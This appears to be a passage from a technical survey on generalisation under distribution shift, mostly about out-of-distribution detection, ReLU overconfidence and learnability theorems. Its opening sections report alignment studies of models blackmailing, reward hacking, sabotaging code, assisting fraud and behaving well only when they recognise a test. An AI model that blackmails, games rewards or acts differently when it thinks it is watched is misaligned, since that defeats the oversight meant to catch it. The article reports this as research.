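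In a less similar set of examples, a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice, so the model never had to decide what to do itself. Training on 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of this data reduced harmful behaviour about as much as training on 85 million tokens of near-copies, and it produced the best overall result on the audits.

Before training, Claude rewrote the answer to each dilemma so that it followed Anthropic's written principles more closely. Without this step, the rate of harmful behaviour was 19% instead of about 1%. Varied dilemmas were therefore of little use unless the answers showed the right reasoning.

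Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about those principles and on stories about AI systems behaving well, most of which were unrelated to the test scenarios. In one experiment, this cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Further training by trial and error did not remove the benefits of the documents.

### Transfer across many tests

The broadest measurements come from *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, a 2026 OpenAI study by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries responses and a grader rewards the better ones. They generated conversations that tested 15 traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, in 12 areas including health, law and engineering. In one conversation, a user wants to update the software on hundreds of working robots just to make their lights brighter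 for a visitor. The grader rewards a plan that limits the update to a few robots and makes it reversible.

These conversations made up 5% of one model's reinforcement learning. A comparison model started from the same point and used the same amount of computing, but trained only on standard data. The model trained on the conversations did better on 44 of 53 tests that other teams or researchers had built independently, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. Its scores were statistically significantly higher on 30 tests and significantly lower on three.

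They then restricted the special conversations to health and tested the model on other subjects. The model did better than the comparison model on 17 of 19 tests, with an average gain of 11.3 points. One test used programming problems that were impossible to solve honestly, and scored models on how well they avoided cheating. The score rose from 13.6% to 40.0%, a large gain from training on health conversations but still a poor score. On a test of general misalignment, the gain was 3.7 points and could easily have been due to chance.

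A further experiment suggests that the variety of the conversations did not by itself produce the gains. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the same conversations, but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions. It showed no significant improvement on any of ten tests, whereas rewarding the beneficial traits led to significant gains on seven. Broader inputs seem to help only if the model learns from the reward what the situations have in common.

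Pretraining had already exposed these models to a vast amount of text, presumably including many discussions of cheating and deception. This can't explain the difference from the comparison model, which started from the same point. But the later training may have worked by making the model apply ideas it already had, and it might not work as well in situations for which the model has no suitable ideas.

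### When training on documents fails to carry over

Other experiments found much less transfer. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports training one model on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behaved well, and another on the same number about systems that behaved badly. A third model was trained on neither set. All three were then trained on mathematics, programming and other reasoning tasks, without safety training.

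The documents had the expected effect on multiple-choice questions about similar scenarios, and a smaller effect on slightly less similar questions from a textbook. On most of the chat tests, documents about well-behaved AI systems and documents about badly behaved ones led to similar results, and both did at least as well as no documents. In agent tasks, the average scores of the three models did not differ significantly.

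Li, Wichers and colleagues also found that training on documents had much less effect alone than when it was followed by examples of good behaviour, so the lack of safety training may explain part of the result in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*. That paper's documents also described fictional choices, whereas those used by Li, Wichers and colleagues explained a set of principles. The paper doesn't separate these two explanations.

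*Reward hacking* means getting a high score without doing the intended task, for example by making a program exit before its tests run. Models that learn to do this can start misbehaving in unrelated situations too. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tried to prevent this by training a model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as an acceptable way to help developers find flaws. They hoped the model would then learn to cheat on tests without becoming worse in other ways.

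The model gave the intended view when questioned and defended it in debates. But after it learned reward hacking, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 over four training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models trained without the documents, so the documents apparently made the problem worse. In models without the documents, a short instruction during the reward-hacking training, saying that reward hacking was acceptable, prevented the wider misbehaviour.

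In a separate experiment, documents linking reward hacking to particular ethical views led models to adopt those views after learning to hack. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create new associations but are less effective at overriding old ones. This fits the cheese experiment, where the model probably had no strong prior associations with liking cream cheese. Their conclusion also means that a model's answers about its principles are weak evidence of how later training will change its behaviour.

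Developers also keep finding failures in new situations. A year after the original blackmail tests, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) described four more kinds of misbehaviour by leading models acting as agents in experiments, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave well in a test because it has recognised that it is being tested. Image classifiers can have a similar problem when they learn which collection a picture comes from instead of what it shows. If artificial dilemmas have a recognisable style, a model can learn to behave well whenever it detects that style. It would then pass new tests written in that style but might still behave badly in real use.

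*Where we are on evaluation awareness* argues that training on scenarios that resemble tests could make models more likely to recognise when they are being tested. It describes an evaluation of Meta's model Muse Spark by the testing organisation Apollo, in which the model named Apollo in its written reasoning and called scenarios "classic alignment honeypots". *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

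*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises conflicting evidence on how much this awareness changes behaviour. Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that adding thoughts about being tested to a model's written reasoning, or removing them, changed how often it secretly broke rules. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) altered models' awareness of tests and found effects that differed in size and even direction between models. Knecht and colleagues (2026) found that adding or removing such thoughts had at most small effects on the answers of openly available reasoning models. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so editing its written reasoning may not remove the awareness.

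More realistic tests would help, but developers rarely let models make very high-stakes decisions, so a model asked to make one would still have good reason to suspect a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), which describes the UK AI Security Institute's methods, argues that behaviour in the test is still a reasonable guide if the same task would arouse the same suspicion in real use. The argument is weaker if the test contains other clues that real use would not, such as invented company names or implausibly convenient evidence.

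This uncertainty affects the evidence for transfer. The advice conversations that Kutasov and colleagues used look very different from the blackmail tests, so they are less likely than near-copies to have taught the model to recognise those tests. But the tests were still artificial. In describing its document experiments, OpenAI acknowledges that such training might improve scores by making models more aware of tests, and recommends that later studies control for this.

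## Why real-valued inputs leave most shifts untried

Many shifts, such as changes in fog density, camera angle or brightness, vary over real numbers. Every training set is finite, so none can include every possible value. It doesn't need to, because a network that recognises a car at one brightness will almost certainly recognise it at a slightly different one. The practical question is how many examples it takes to have one reasonably close to every possible value.

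### Counting the settings

Suppose that engineers rescale each shift parameter to run from 0 to 1, and want an example within 0.1 of every setting. For brightness alone, five examples are enough, at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. If camera angle varies too, each of the five brightness levels has to be paired with five angles, which takes 25 examples. With $k$ parameters, the number is $5^k$:

| Parameters | Examples needed |
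|---|---|
| 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 125 |
| 10 | about 9.8 million |
| 20 | about $9.5\times10^{13}$ |

Images from a road camera can easily vary in ten parameters, including brightness, fog, rain, blur, dirt on the lens and the height of the sun. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) gives the general rule that filling $d$ dimensions with small cubes of side $\epsilon$ takes about $(1/\epsilon)^d$ examples. Here the side is 0.2, so $k$ parameters require about $5^k$ examples. Halving the tolerance to 0.05 would halve the side to 0.1 and raise the requirement to about $10^k$. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains that Richard Bellman coined the name "curse of dimensionality" for the problems caused by this exponential growth.

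These figures assume perfectly spaced examples. If the settings are random, it takes about 163 million examples on average to get at least one in each of the 9.8 million cubes for ten parameters. Real collections are less even than random ones, since most photographs show ordinary weather. With twenty parameters, even a billion perfectly spaced photographs would cover only about 0.001% of the settings.

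The count is also based on the assumption that every combination might matter, because two shifts can together cause an error that neither would cause alone. Fog that cuts the lead of the "car" logit from 4 to 1, as in the earlier example, leaves the answer right. So does darkness that cuts the lead by 2, but fog and darkness together make the answer wrong. If each parameter affected the network separately, engineers could test them one at a time, and ten parameters would need only 50 examples.

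Some parameters have no upper limit, such as the distance to an object or the time since training. Each example covers an interval of length at most 0.2, so $n$ examples cover at most $0.2n$, and no finite number of examples can cover the whole range. A looser tolerance at large values would extend the coverage, but the training set would still have a largest value, with an endless range above it.

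Digital inputs can take only finitely many values. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so there are $256^{3072}$ such images, or about $10^{7398}$. This finiteness matters for one theorem in learning theory, but it makes no difference when collecting data.

### Stronger and weaker versions of one shift

Even when a shift varies only in strength, a model can do well at one level and much worse at the next. Li, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness May Be More Brittle than We Think*, added random noise to handwritten digits at ten levels. The standard deviation of the noise rose by 0.08 per level, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. They trained twenty small networks on clean digits and digits with level 1 noise, then selected the three that did best at level 4. Those three averaged 77.8% accuracy at level 4, 47.7% at level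 5 and 26.5% at level 6, compared with 10% for guessing.

ResNet-50, a much larger network, did better, but its accuracy also fell quickly, from 97.4% to 84.0% and then 54.8%. Special training methods didn't reliably help. One that blends training images raised the small network's accuracy at level 6 to 69.2% but lowered the larger network's to 26.6%.

Another experiment used a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet, with its features left unchanged and only a simple classifier trained on top. The table shows how accuracy changed as noisier digits were added to the training set.

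| Noise levels in training | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.8% | 24.8% | 16.7% | 12.4% | 10.9% | 10.3% |
| 1 | 97.3% | 90.2% | 62.9% | 33.1% | 20.1% | 15.4% |
| 1 and 2 | 97.6% | 95.8% | 88.2% | 65.4% | 39.9% | 25.6% |
| 1 to 4 | 96.6% | 96.1% | 93.5% | 87.4% | 74.4% | 54.4% |

Each added level helps for only a step or two beyond the training range. Broader pre-training didn't solve the problem. With features from a ResNet-50 version of CLIP, accuracy fell from 98.1% on clean digits to 55.4% at the first noise level. A network trained from scratch on clean digits was over 40 percentage points more accurate at that level. Li, Hong and colleagues suspect that such noise is very rare in CLIP's training data.

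Robustness to strong shifts doesn't always carry over to weaker ones, so engineers can't rely on training with only the strongest version of each shift. Networks trained on clean and very noisy digits generally also did well at the noise levels in between. But training on upright and strongly rotated digits could make accuracy on slightly rotated ones worse than training on upright digits alone.

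A third test imitated photographs taken in poor light by darkening CIFAR-10 pictures and adding noise. Training on clean pictures and pictures degraded to severity level 5 made the network more robust at milder levels, but training on clean pictures and pictures degraded to level 10 significantly lowered accuracy at milder levels and even on clean pictures.

A plausible explanation is that a method for handling heavy noise, such as averaging neighbouring pixels, also works on light noise. But a digit turned by 80° has its strokes in different places from one turned by 10°, so a network can learn the two orientations in its training set without learning anything about the angles between them. Whether one strong example can replace many weaker ones therefore depends on the shift, and engineers may not know whether it can until they test the levels in between.

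### Confidence far from the training data

Outlier exposure can make a classifier unsure where there are training outliers. Its behavior beyond them depends partly on the network's design. Many networks, including ResNets, use rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise, so its graph is two straight lines joined at a bend. The other operations in a simple ReLU network are linear, so each logit is also made of straight or flat pieces joined at bends.

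A case with one input, $x$, and two classes shows why this matters. Suppose that all the training data lie between 0 and 1, and that the first class's logit minus the second's is $s=2x-1$. The confidence in the first class is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

This is 73% at $x=1$ and 99.3% at $x=3$, although there are no data near 3. To correct this, engineers add a training outlier at $x=3$, and the network learns a bend at $x=2$:

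$$s=2x-1-5\max(0,\,x-2)$$

The score at $x=3$ is now 0, so the network gives each class 50%, which is the goal of outlier exposure. But the line continues downwards. At $x=4$ the score is $-3$, so the network is 95% confident in the *second* class, and at $x=6$ it is 99.99% confident.

Adding $3\max(0,x-3)$ would flatten the line and keep confidence at 50% for every $x$ above 3, but only if the slopes cancel exactly. If a slope of 0.01 remains, the score reaches 5 at $x=503$, and confidence returns to 99.3%. An outlier at $x=4$ would hardly reveal the error, because the score there would be only 0.01.

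More data doesn't remove this difficulty. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) explains that additional examples position the bends within the training range, while the outermost pieces extend without end. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that the predictions of trained two-layer ReLU networks quickly become linear as inputs move out of the training range along any direction from the origin.

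Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved the general result for classifiers. Take an input $x$ and multiply all its values by a growing factor $\alpha$:

1. The network's bends divide the input space into finitely many regions. Within each region, every logit is linear.
2. The regions are convex, meaning that each contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. A ray that leaves a region therefore can't return to it, so the ray must eventually enter a region that it never leaves.
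3. In that last region, each logit changes at a constant rate as $\alpha$ grows. The class with the highest rate overtakes the others, and its lead grows without limit.
4. The softmax function turns this growing lead into a confidence that approaches 100%.

The proof applies to almost every direction if no two classes have identical weights in a region, which is almost always true of a trained network. Training on outliers can make the network unsure over a wider range, but under this condition its confidence still approaches 100% farther out.

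Hein and colleagues measured how far out this happens by multiplying images of random noise by increasing factors until the network was 99.9% confident in some class. They compared ordinary training with training the network to have low confidence on smoothed noise that had been altered in small steps to make it as confident as possible.

| Ordinary task | Median factor, ordinary training | Median factor, noise outliers |
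|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.5 | $3.0\times10^{15}$ |
| House numbers | 28.1 | 49.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 45.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 9.9 |

For handwritten digits, the training pushed the problem so far out that it hardly matters, but for CIFAR-100 the median factor didn't change. Lower confidence on noise also didn't reliably help the networks detect other outliers. The CIFAR-10 network's AUROC rose from 85.0% to 98.1% on house numbers but fell slightly, from 85.6% to 85.2%, on CIFAR-100.

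In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà (2020) prove that a single ReLU network becomes fully confident in one class as one input value grows without limit, under conditions similar to those of the earlier theorem. They consider tables of numbers such as patient records, where a change of units or a faulty instrument could produce an enormous value. Combining several networks doesn't necessarily solve this, because four common measures of uncertainty, including disagreement between the networks, level off at a fixed value as the input value grows.

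A score that has levelled off can't give a stronger warning as the input becomes more extreme, even if it levelled off at a high value. The result fails when increasing the input value doesn't affect some of the logits, as happens when the increase moves the input parallel to a boundary between classes. In the experiments, a group of networks trained to differ from one another had fewer large areas of constant uncertainty.

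Other network designs avoid the endless rise. Hein and colleagues prove that a radial basis function network, whose output depends on the input's distances to the training examples, gives every class nearly the same probability when the input is far from all of them. Layer normalisation rescales the values inside a network to a standard size. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that one such layer keeps the expected output of an infinitely wide trained network within a fixed limit for every input.

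Their experiments with ordinary networks support this. When fitted to a curve, standard ReLU networks continued the local trend in a straight line, while those with layer normalisation quickly levelled off. Levelling off would be valuable for a robot arm that receives brighter pixels than any in its training data, because extreme outputs could be dangerous. But a bounded output can still be wrong, and a two-class classifier whose logits stay 5 apart remains 99.3% confident however far the input is from the training data.

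### Bounded pixels and drift to a constant

The theorem about growing confidence doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values have a maximum. Hein and colleagues point this out, but their tests show that the limit doesn't rule out high confidence. When they multiplied noise and clipped it to the valid range, between 98.7% and 99.9% of the resulting images still got a confidence above 95% with ordinary training. Training on noise reduced this share to 3.4% or less on three tasks, but only to 50.2% on house numbers.

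These images are a poor model of unfamiliar photographs, though. At a factor of 8.1, about seven-eighths of the noise values reach the maximum, so the image is nearly white. Photographs of deer or foggy streets are unfamiliar in a different way, and networks are often less confident about them.

*Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) explains why softmax confidence is often lower on unfamiliar images. A trained network responds strongly to the patterns that distinguish its classes. An unfamiliar image usually lacks those patterns or contains them in odd combinations, so the values in the last hidden layer tend to be small or poorly matched to any class. The logits are then closer together, which lowers the softmax confidence. In common image tests, using this confidence to detect outliers gives an AUROC of 75% to 99%. When it fails, it is usually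 because the outliers share features with known classes, as the dogs did with the cats, rather than because confidence grows with distance.

Small features affect predictions as well as confidence. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that predictions often drift towards one constant as inputs become less like the training data. The constant is close to the best prediction possible without using the input. For a classifier, that prediction gives each class a probability equal to its frequency in training, or 20% each for five equally common classes. The drift appeared across eight datasets of images and text, with several network designs and loss functions.

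They traced the drift to two tendencies. First, the weights in later layers respond mainly to the directions in which training features vary, and features from unfamiliar inputs fit those directions less well. The signal therefore shrinks from layer to layer, and the output comes to depend mostly on the network's fixed offsets, called biases. Second, the trained biases together produce an output close to that best constant.

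Engineers can use this to make a system cautious without training on any outliers. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward for each possible action on CIFAR-10. A correct class earned 1 point, a wrong one cost 4, and abstaining earned 0. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for always choosing the same class is

$$0.1\times1+0.9\times(-4)=-3.5$$

Abstaining is therefore the best action when the network falls back on its constant prediction. The network abstained more often as the pictures got noisier. An ordinary classifier could also abstain but almost never did, because abstaining was never the correct answer in its training and so had no probability in the constant prediction it drifted towards. The reward-predicting network outscored the classifier by more as the shift grew, on this dataset and three others.

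The drift doesn't always happen. When an attacker altered images of digits, predictions moved away from the constant, probably because the alterations produced features that the network responded to strongly. A network that estimated people's ages drifted towards its constant when the pictures were blurred, but it predicted higher ages when they had impulse noise, which it may have learned to treat as wrinkles because of the uneven texture. Even when a shift does cause drift, the trend is an average over many pictures, so a network can still be confidently wrong about some of them.

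This behaviour helps with detection more than generalisation. If a model assigns a car in fog a probability of 20% for every class, the system can detect that the prediction is uncertain, but it can't identify the car.

### Real images vary in fewer ways than their pixels

Almost all of the $10^{7398}$ possible small images look like static. Real photographs vary in far fewer ways, because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar and objects have regular shapes. The *intrinsic dimension* of a dataset is roughly the smallest number of variables needed to describe its examples. An ImageNet picture has 150,528 pixel values, but *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) estimates the dataset's intrinsic dimension at 26 to 43. In its experiments, the number of examples needed for learning depended closely on the intrinsic dimension and little on the number of pixels.

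This makes the problem much smaller, but covering still isn't feasible. With the same tolerance of 0.1, covering 26 dimensions would take about $1.5\times10^{18}$ examples, more than a trillion for every training picture in ImageNet. The comparison is rough because the variables behind photographs don't all range from 0 to 1.

The estimate also describes ordinary photographs, and shifted inputs can vary in ways that those photographs do not. Independent noise on every pixel is an extreme case because it adds a dimension for each pixel value. The low dimension of the training data therefore gives little assurance about inputs from another source.

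However, networks trained on ImageNet recognise new photographs, so they evidently don't need a training example near every possible input. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) make a similar argument in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, using the *convex hull* of the training data, the smallest convex region that contains it. For points on a map, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around all of them. They count a new input as interpolation if it falls inside the hull, and as extrapolation otherwise.

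For points spread evenly through a ball in $d$ dimensions, a theorem they cite says that, as $d$ grows, a new point almost certainly falls outside the hull unless the number of training points exceeds roughly

$$\frac{2^{d/2}}{d}$$

For 100 dimensions, this is about $1.1\times10^{13}$. A low intrinsic dimension doesn't necessarily help, because a curve can twist through many dimensions even though one number specifies a position along it.

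They also tested real images, using features from a network pre-trained on ImageNet. With ten randomly chosen features, 90% of ImageNet test images fell inside the hull of the training images, but with thirty, only 1% did. So ordinary test images, on which networks do well, are almost always outside the hull. This shows that failing to surround or cover the input space with examples doesn't by itself imply a failure to generalise. It doesn't show that networks can handle fog or new kinds of noise, since the test images came from the same source as the training images.

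### Learning what to ignore

A network can generalise without covering every setting by learning an *invariance*, a change that leaves the right answer the same. For example, if a program divides every pixel by the picture's average brightness, doubling all the pixel values does not change the network's input. One example then covers every overall brightness, and the number of examples needed falls from $5^k$ to $5^{k-1}$. This works even for a parameter with no upper limit, although in practice it fails once the camera records everything as white. With ten parameters, three such invariances would reduce the number of examples needed from 9.8 million to 78,125.

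*Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) gives an example with the function $\sin x$, which repeats every $2\pi$. A network trained on values of $x$ from $-\pi$ to $\pi$ fails outside that range. If the network instead receives the pair $(\sin x,\cos x)$ as input, every $x$, however large, becomes a point on the same circle, so inputs from far outside the training range coincide with inputs from inside it.

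The demonstration is almost too easy, because the answer is one of the two numbers supplied. It also depends on the engineers knowing that the pattern repeats, which the training data can't establish. Within the same range, the polynomial

$$x-\frac{x^3}{3!}+\frac{x^5}{5!}-\frac{x^7}{7!}+\frac{x^9}{9!}$$

never differs from $\sin x$ by more than 0.007. At $x=2\pi$, however, the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 11.9. If the polynomial were the true pattern, the circular inputs would lead to a badly wrong answer there. More examples between $-\pi$ and $\pi$ would hardly help to tell the two apart if the measurements contained even slight errors.

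Networks sometimes learn an invariance from examples. The digit classifiers seem to have done this, since training on heavy noise protected them against lighter noise. But networks can also learn something narrower. In 2018 experiments by Geirhos and colleagues, training on salt-and-pepper noise barely helped with uniform noise, although an invariance to both would also have fitted the training data.

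The counting argument means that no training set can include an example of every shift. A network with the right invariance can still handle infinitely many settings after training on a few, but testing it on a finite number of settings can't confirm that it will handle all the others.

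## What learning theory proves about unseen inputs

A network with the right invariance can handle shifts that were absent from its training data, so the number of possible shifts doesn't determine whether training can succeed. Learning theory, the mathematical study of what programs can learn from limited data, partly answers this question. Its basic limit on unseen inputs can be explained with almost no mathematics.

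Suppose two possible worlds give the engineers the same training set, outliers included. They differ only in a region of input space with no training examples, such as photographs of a certain low, three-wheeled vehicle. In one world these vehicles are a local make of car, and in the other they are ride-on lawnmowers, which belong to none of the five classes. Because the data are the same, training produces the same detector in both worlds. If the detector accepts these photographs, it is wrong about the lawnmowers, and if it flags them, it is wrong about the cars. If training involves chance, the detector has the same odds of accepting them in both worlds, so in one world it is wrong at least half the time. A better loss function or a larger network doesn't help, because neither adds information about which world is real.

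A random sample can easily miss such a region. If the region holds 0.1% of ordinary inputs, the chance that 1,000 training examples all miss it is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. Flagging everything in that one region would wrongly reject only 0.1% of ordinary inputs. But if ordinary inputs are spread evenly over a thousand such regions, the same 1,000 examples miss about 368 of them. A detector that flags everything unfamiliar then rejects about 37% of ordinary inputs, while one that accepts unfamiliar inputs might accept every outlier. Ten thousand examples would very probably include some from all thousand regions, but if there were a million regions, they would cover at most 1% of them.

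The two worlds in this argument may not be equally plausible. Engineers usually know something beyond what their training set contains, and every positive result in this field turns such knowledge into an assumption that rules out one of the worlds. How much a result proves about a real system depends on whether anyone can check its assumption.

### What "learnable" means

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, worked out when detection is possible for a program that trains only on ordinary labeled examples. After deployment, a share $\alpha$ of its inputs are outliers. If $R_{\text{in}}$ is a detector's average error on ordinary inputs and $R_{\text{out}}$ its average error on outliers, its overall error is

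$$R=(1-\alpha)R_{\text{in}}+\alpha R_{\text{out}}$$

Detection is *learnable*, for a given class of detectors and collection of possible worlds, if a single training algorithm gets close to the best detector in the class in every world. With $n$ training examples, the algorithm's expected error may exceed that of the best detector by at most $\epsilon(n)$, a bound that must be the same for all the worlds and shrink to zero as $n$ grows.

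This standard is demanding because an algorithm that fails in even one world does not meet it. The algorithm must also work for every value of $\alpha$, since ordinary examples contain no information about how common outliers will be. But the standard is lenient in another way, because it compares the result only with the best detector in the class. A class whose only detector is useless therefore counts as learnable.

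### When ordinary inputs and outliers overlap

Fang and colleagues prove that if the in-distribution and out-of-distribution sources can be any distributions, detection is not learnable for any class of models in which at least two differ in which inputs they flag. The difficulty comes from inputs that both sources can produce.

Low sun can turn a road photograph completely white, and so can a broken camera. Suppose that 2% of ordinary images and half of all outliers are completely white. The best way to treat a white image then depends on how common outliers are:

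| Share of outliers | Error from accepting white images | Error from flagging them |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 5.0% | 1.8% |

The ordinary training data are the same in both rows, so no algorithm can tell which choice is better.

AUROC doesn't depend on the share of outliers, but Fang and colleagues prove a similar result for it. Suppose ordinary inputs are two equally common images, and all outliers are copies of one of them. A detector that ranks the copied image as more suspicious has an AUROC of 75%, but the same ranking gets 25% if the outliers are copies of the other image. Ordinary examples don't show which image the outliers will copy.

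These theorems don't imply that detectors fail on real road scenes. If white images were one in a million, the wrong choice would barely raise the error, but the definition requires the excess error to shrink to zero. The theorems also cover every conceivable pair of sources, including pairs that would never occur in camera images.

### When they don't overlap

It might seem that detection should be learnable if no outlier can ever look exactly like an ordinary input. Fang and colleagues prove that it still isn't, for any class of detectors that meets three conditions:

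- For every input, at least one detector in the class flags it.
- There is no limit on how many inputs the detectors can accept.
- The class has a finite *VC dimension* (named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis), which is the largest number of inputs that its detectors can split into accepted and flagged in every possible way.

Neural networks of a fixed size usually meet all three conditions. The last, a finite VC dimension, is surprising because it normally makes ordinary classification learnable. Here it means that some arrangements of ordinary inputs and outliers are too complicated for the hypothesis class to represent.

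Detectors that accept one interval of brightness and flag everything else have a VC dimension of 2, because no interval contains 1 and 3 without also containing 2. Suppose ordinary inputs have a brightness of 1 or 3, equally often, and all outliers have a brightness of 2. If 10% of inputs are outliers, accepting the whole range from 1 to 3 is best, with an error of 10%, compared with 45% for accepting only one of the two ordinary values. If 60% are outliers, accepting the whole range gives an error of 60%, and accepting only one value gives 20%. As with the white images, the right choice can't be determined from the training data.

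Fang and colleagues prove that if ordinary inputs and outliers never overlap, a large enough fully connected network can learn to detect outliers if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. In a fully connected network, every unit receives signals from all the units in the layer before. The result also applies to detectors that use such a network's softmax confidence or energy. It assumes that the loss penalizes confusing two known classes no more than flagging an input from a known class as an outlier.

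Digital images satisfy the finiteness condition. Even small ones have about $10^{7398}$ possible versions, but the number is finite. However, finiteness does not restrict how an image relates to its neighbours, so a photograph that differs by one pixel from a training example could be an outlier. The only safe strategy is therefore to memorise the ordinary images one by one. Fang and colleagues show that, with a single known class, the set of available detectors must include one for every way of dividing the possible inputs into ordinary images and outliers, except perhaps the one that flags everything. A network flexible enough to do this for $10^{7398}$ images would be too large for any computer to store.

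More useful results hold under stronger assumptions. One result assumes that every part of the input space produces a reasonable share of either ordinary inputs or outliers, and that neither is concentrated in a tiny region. If the class of detectors isn't too complex and contains a perfect detector for every allowed pair of ordinary and outlier distributions, detection is then learnable, and the error falls almost as fast as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. The limit on concentration ensures that a small mistake in the boundary affects only a few outliers. However, photographs of deer fill a minute part of the space of possible images, so the limit would have to be extremely loose to allow them, and the guarantee would be correspondingly weak.

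### A cautious learner

In the theorem for non-overlapping data, learning fails because the class of detectors is limited, but Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove that a richer class wouldn't solve the problem. They also relax the definition of learnability from *uniform* to *non-uniform*. Under uniform learnability, the number of examples needed is known in advance and is the same for every world. Under non-uniform learnability, the algorithm determines when to stop collecting examples, and may need far more in some worlds than in others.

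Even non-uniform learning fails if the only assumption is that ordinary inputs and outliers don't overlap. The proof compares two cases. In the first, ordinary inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In the second, they skip a gap 0.0001 wide, and all the outliers sit at one point inside it. Even without the gap, 1,000 examples would all miss that stretch about 90% of the time. The gap could be anywhere, so the learner can't safely accept any point it hasn't seen, but if it accepts few points, it rejects most ordinary inputs. If the learner collects more examples, a narrower gap causes the same problem.

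Garov and Chaudhuri prove that if a fraction $\alpha$ of inputs are outliers, every learner has an expected error of at least $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ in some world. With 10% outliers, that is 9%, hardly better than the 10% error of accepting every input. The result also disproves a conjecture that Fang and colleagues published in 2022, because it holds even for a class with a VC dimension of 1 that contains a perfect detector for every world in the proof.

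Detection becomes learnable if the engineers know a minimum distance, $\tau$, between outliers and all possible ordinary inputs. The learner can then accept any input closer than $\tau$ to an ordinary training example and flag everything else. It never accepts an outlier, because no outlier is that close to an ordinary input. Its only mistakes are flagging ordinary inputs that are at least $\tau$ from every training example, and these become rarer as the training set grows.

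If the town also has a known maximum width, $R$, the number of examples can be fixed in advance. Garov and Chaudhuri divide the space into small cubes, each narrow enough that one example inside it covers the whole cube. In $d$ dimensions there are at most

$$M=\left(\frac{2\sqrt{d}\,R}{\tau}\right)^{d}$$

cubes, and $(M/\epsilon)\ln(M/\epsilon)$ examples keep the error below $\epsilon$ with a probability of at least $1-\epsilon$. For a gap one-tenth of the town's width and $\epsilon=5\%$, this gives:

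| Dimensions | Cubes | Examples that are certain to be enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | about 2,400 |
| 2 | 800 | about 155,000 |
| 3 | about 42,000 | about 11 million |
| 10 | about $10^{18}$ | about $9\times10^{20}$ |

A real problem may need far fewer examples, especially if ordinary inputs occupy only a small part of the space. But the growth is exponential, as it was for the number of fog and brightness settings.

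Without a maximum width, detection is still learnable in the non-uniform sense, but no sample size works for every distribution of inputs. The ordinary inputs could be scattered over so many distant clusters that any fixed number of examples misses most of them, so no learner can guarantee an expected error below the smaller of $\alpha$ and $(1-\alpha)/2$, where $\alpha$ is the fraction of outliers. With 10% outliers, this bound is 10%, the same error as accepting every input.

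A gap isn't the only assumption that works. Detection is also learnable if the density of the outliers is smooth, meaning that there are known constants $C$ and $\gamma$ for which

$$|p_{\text{out}}(x)-p_{\text{out}}(x')|\le C\,|x-x'|^{\gamma}$$

The two sources don't overlap, so the outlier density is zero at every ordinary input, and because it is smooth, it must stay low nearby. With $C=2$ and $\gamma=1$, a gap 0.0001 wide could hold at most one outlier in 100 million, which rules out the world in which every learner above failed. Accepting small cells around the training examples is then safe enough. If the ordinary density is smooth instead, the learner can estimate how common ordinary inputs are in each cell and accept only the cells where they are common.

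Garov and Chaudhuri also consider ordinary inputs that fill a convex region with a continuous density. In this case, a learner that accepts inputs inside the convex hull of its training examples and flags the rest works given enough examples, but it can need a great many. In the thirty-feature test by Balestriero and colleagues, this learner would have flagged 99% of ordinary photographs.

It is hard to know whether real images satisfy any of these assumptions. Moving a photograph of a bus a few pixels sideways can change more pixel values than adding a small deer in the distance, so pixel distance is unlikely to show a clear gap between ordinary inputs and outliers. Features might separate them better, but Li and colleagues' network gave dogs almost the same features as cats. The gap and the smoothness of the outliers also depend on outliers nobody has seen yet.

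Even where the assumptions hold, they help only with detection. A car in thick fog may be far from every training example, and the cautious learner would flag it as readily as it would flag a deer.

The negative theorems are limited because they concern the worst case in a collection of possible data distributions. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties and nobody picks the test outliers to defeat a particular detector. They propose studying average error instead of worst-case error.

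### What training outliers add

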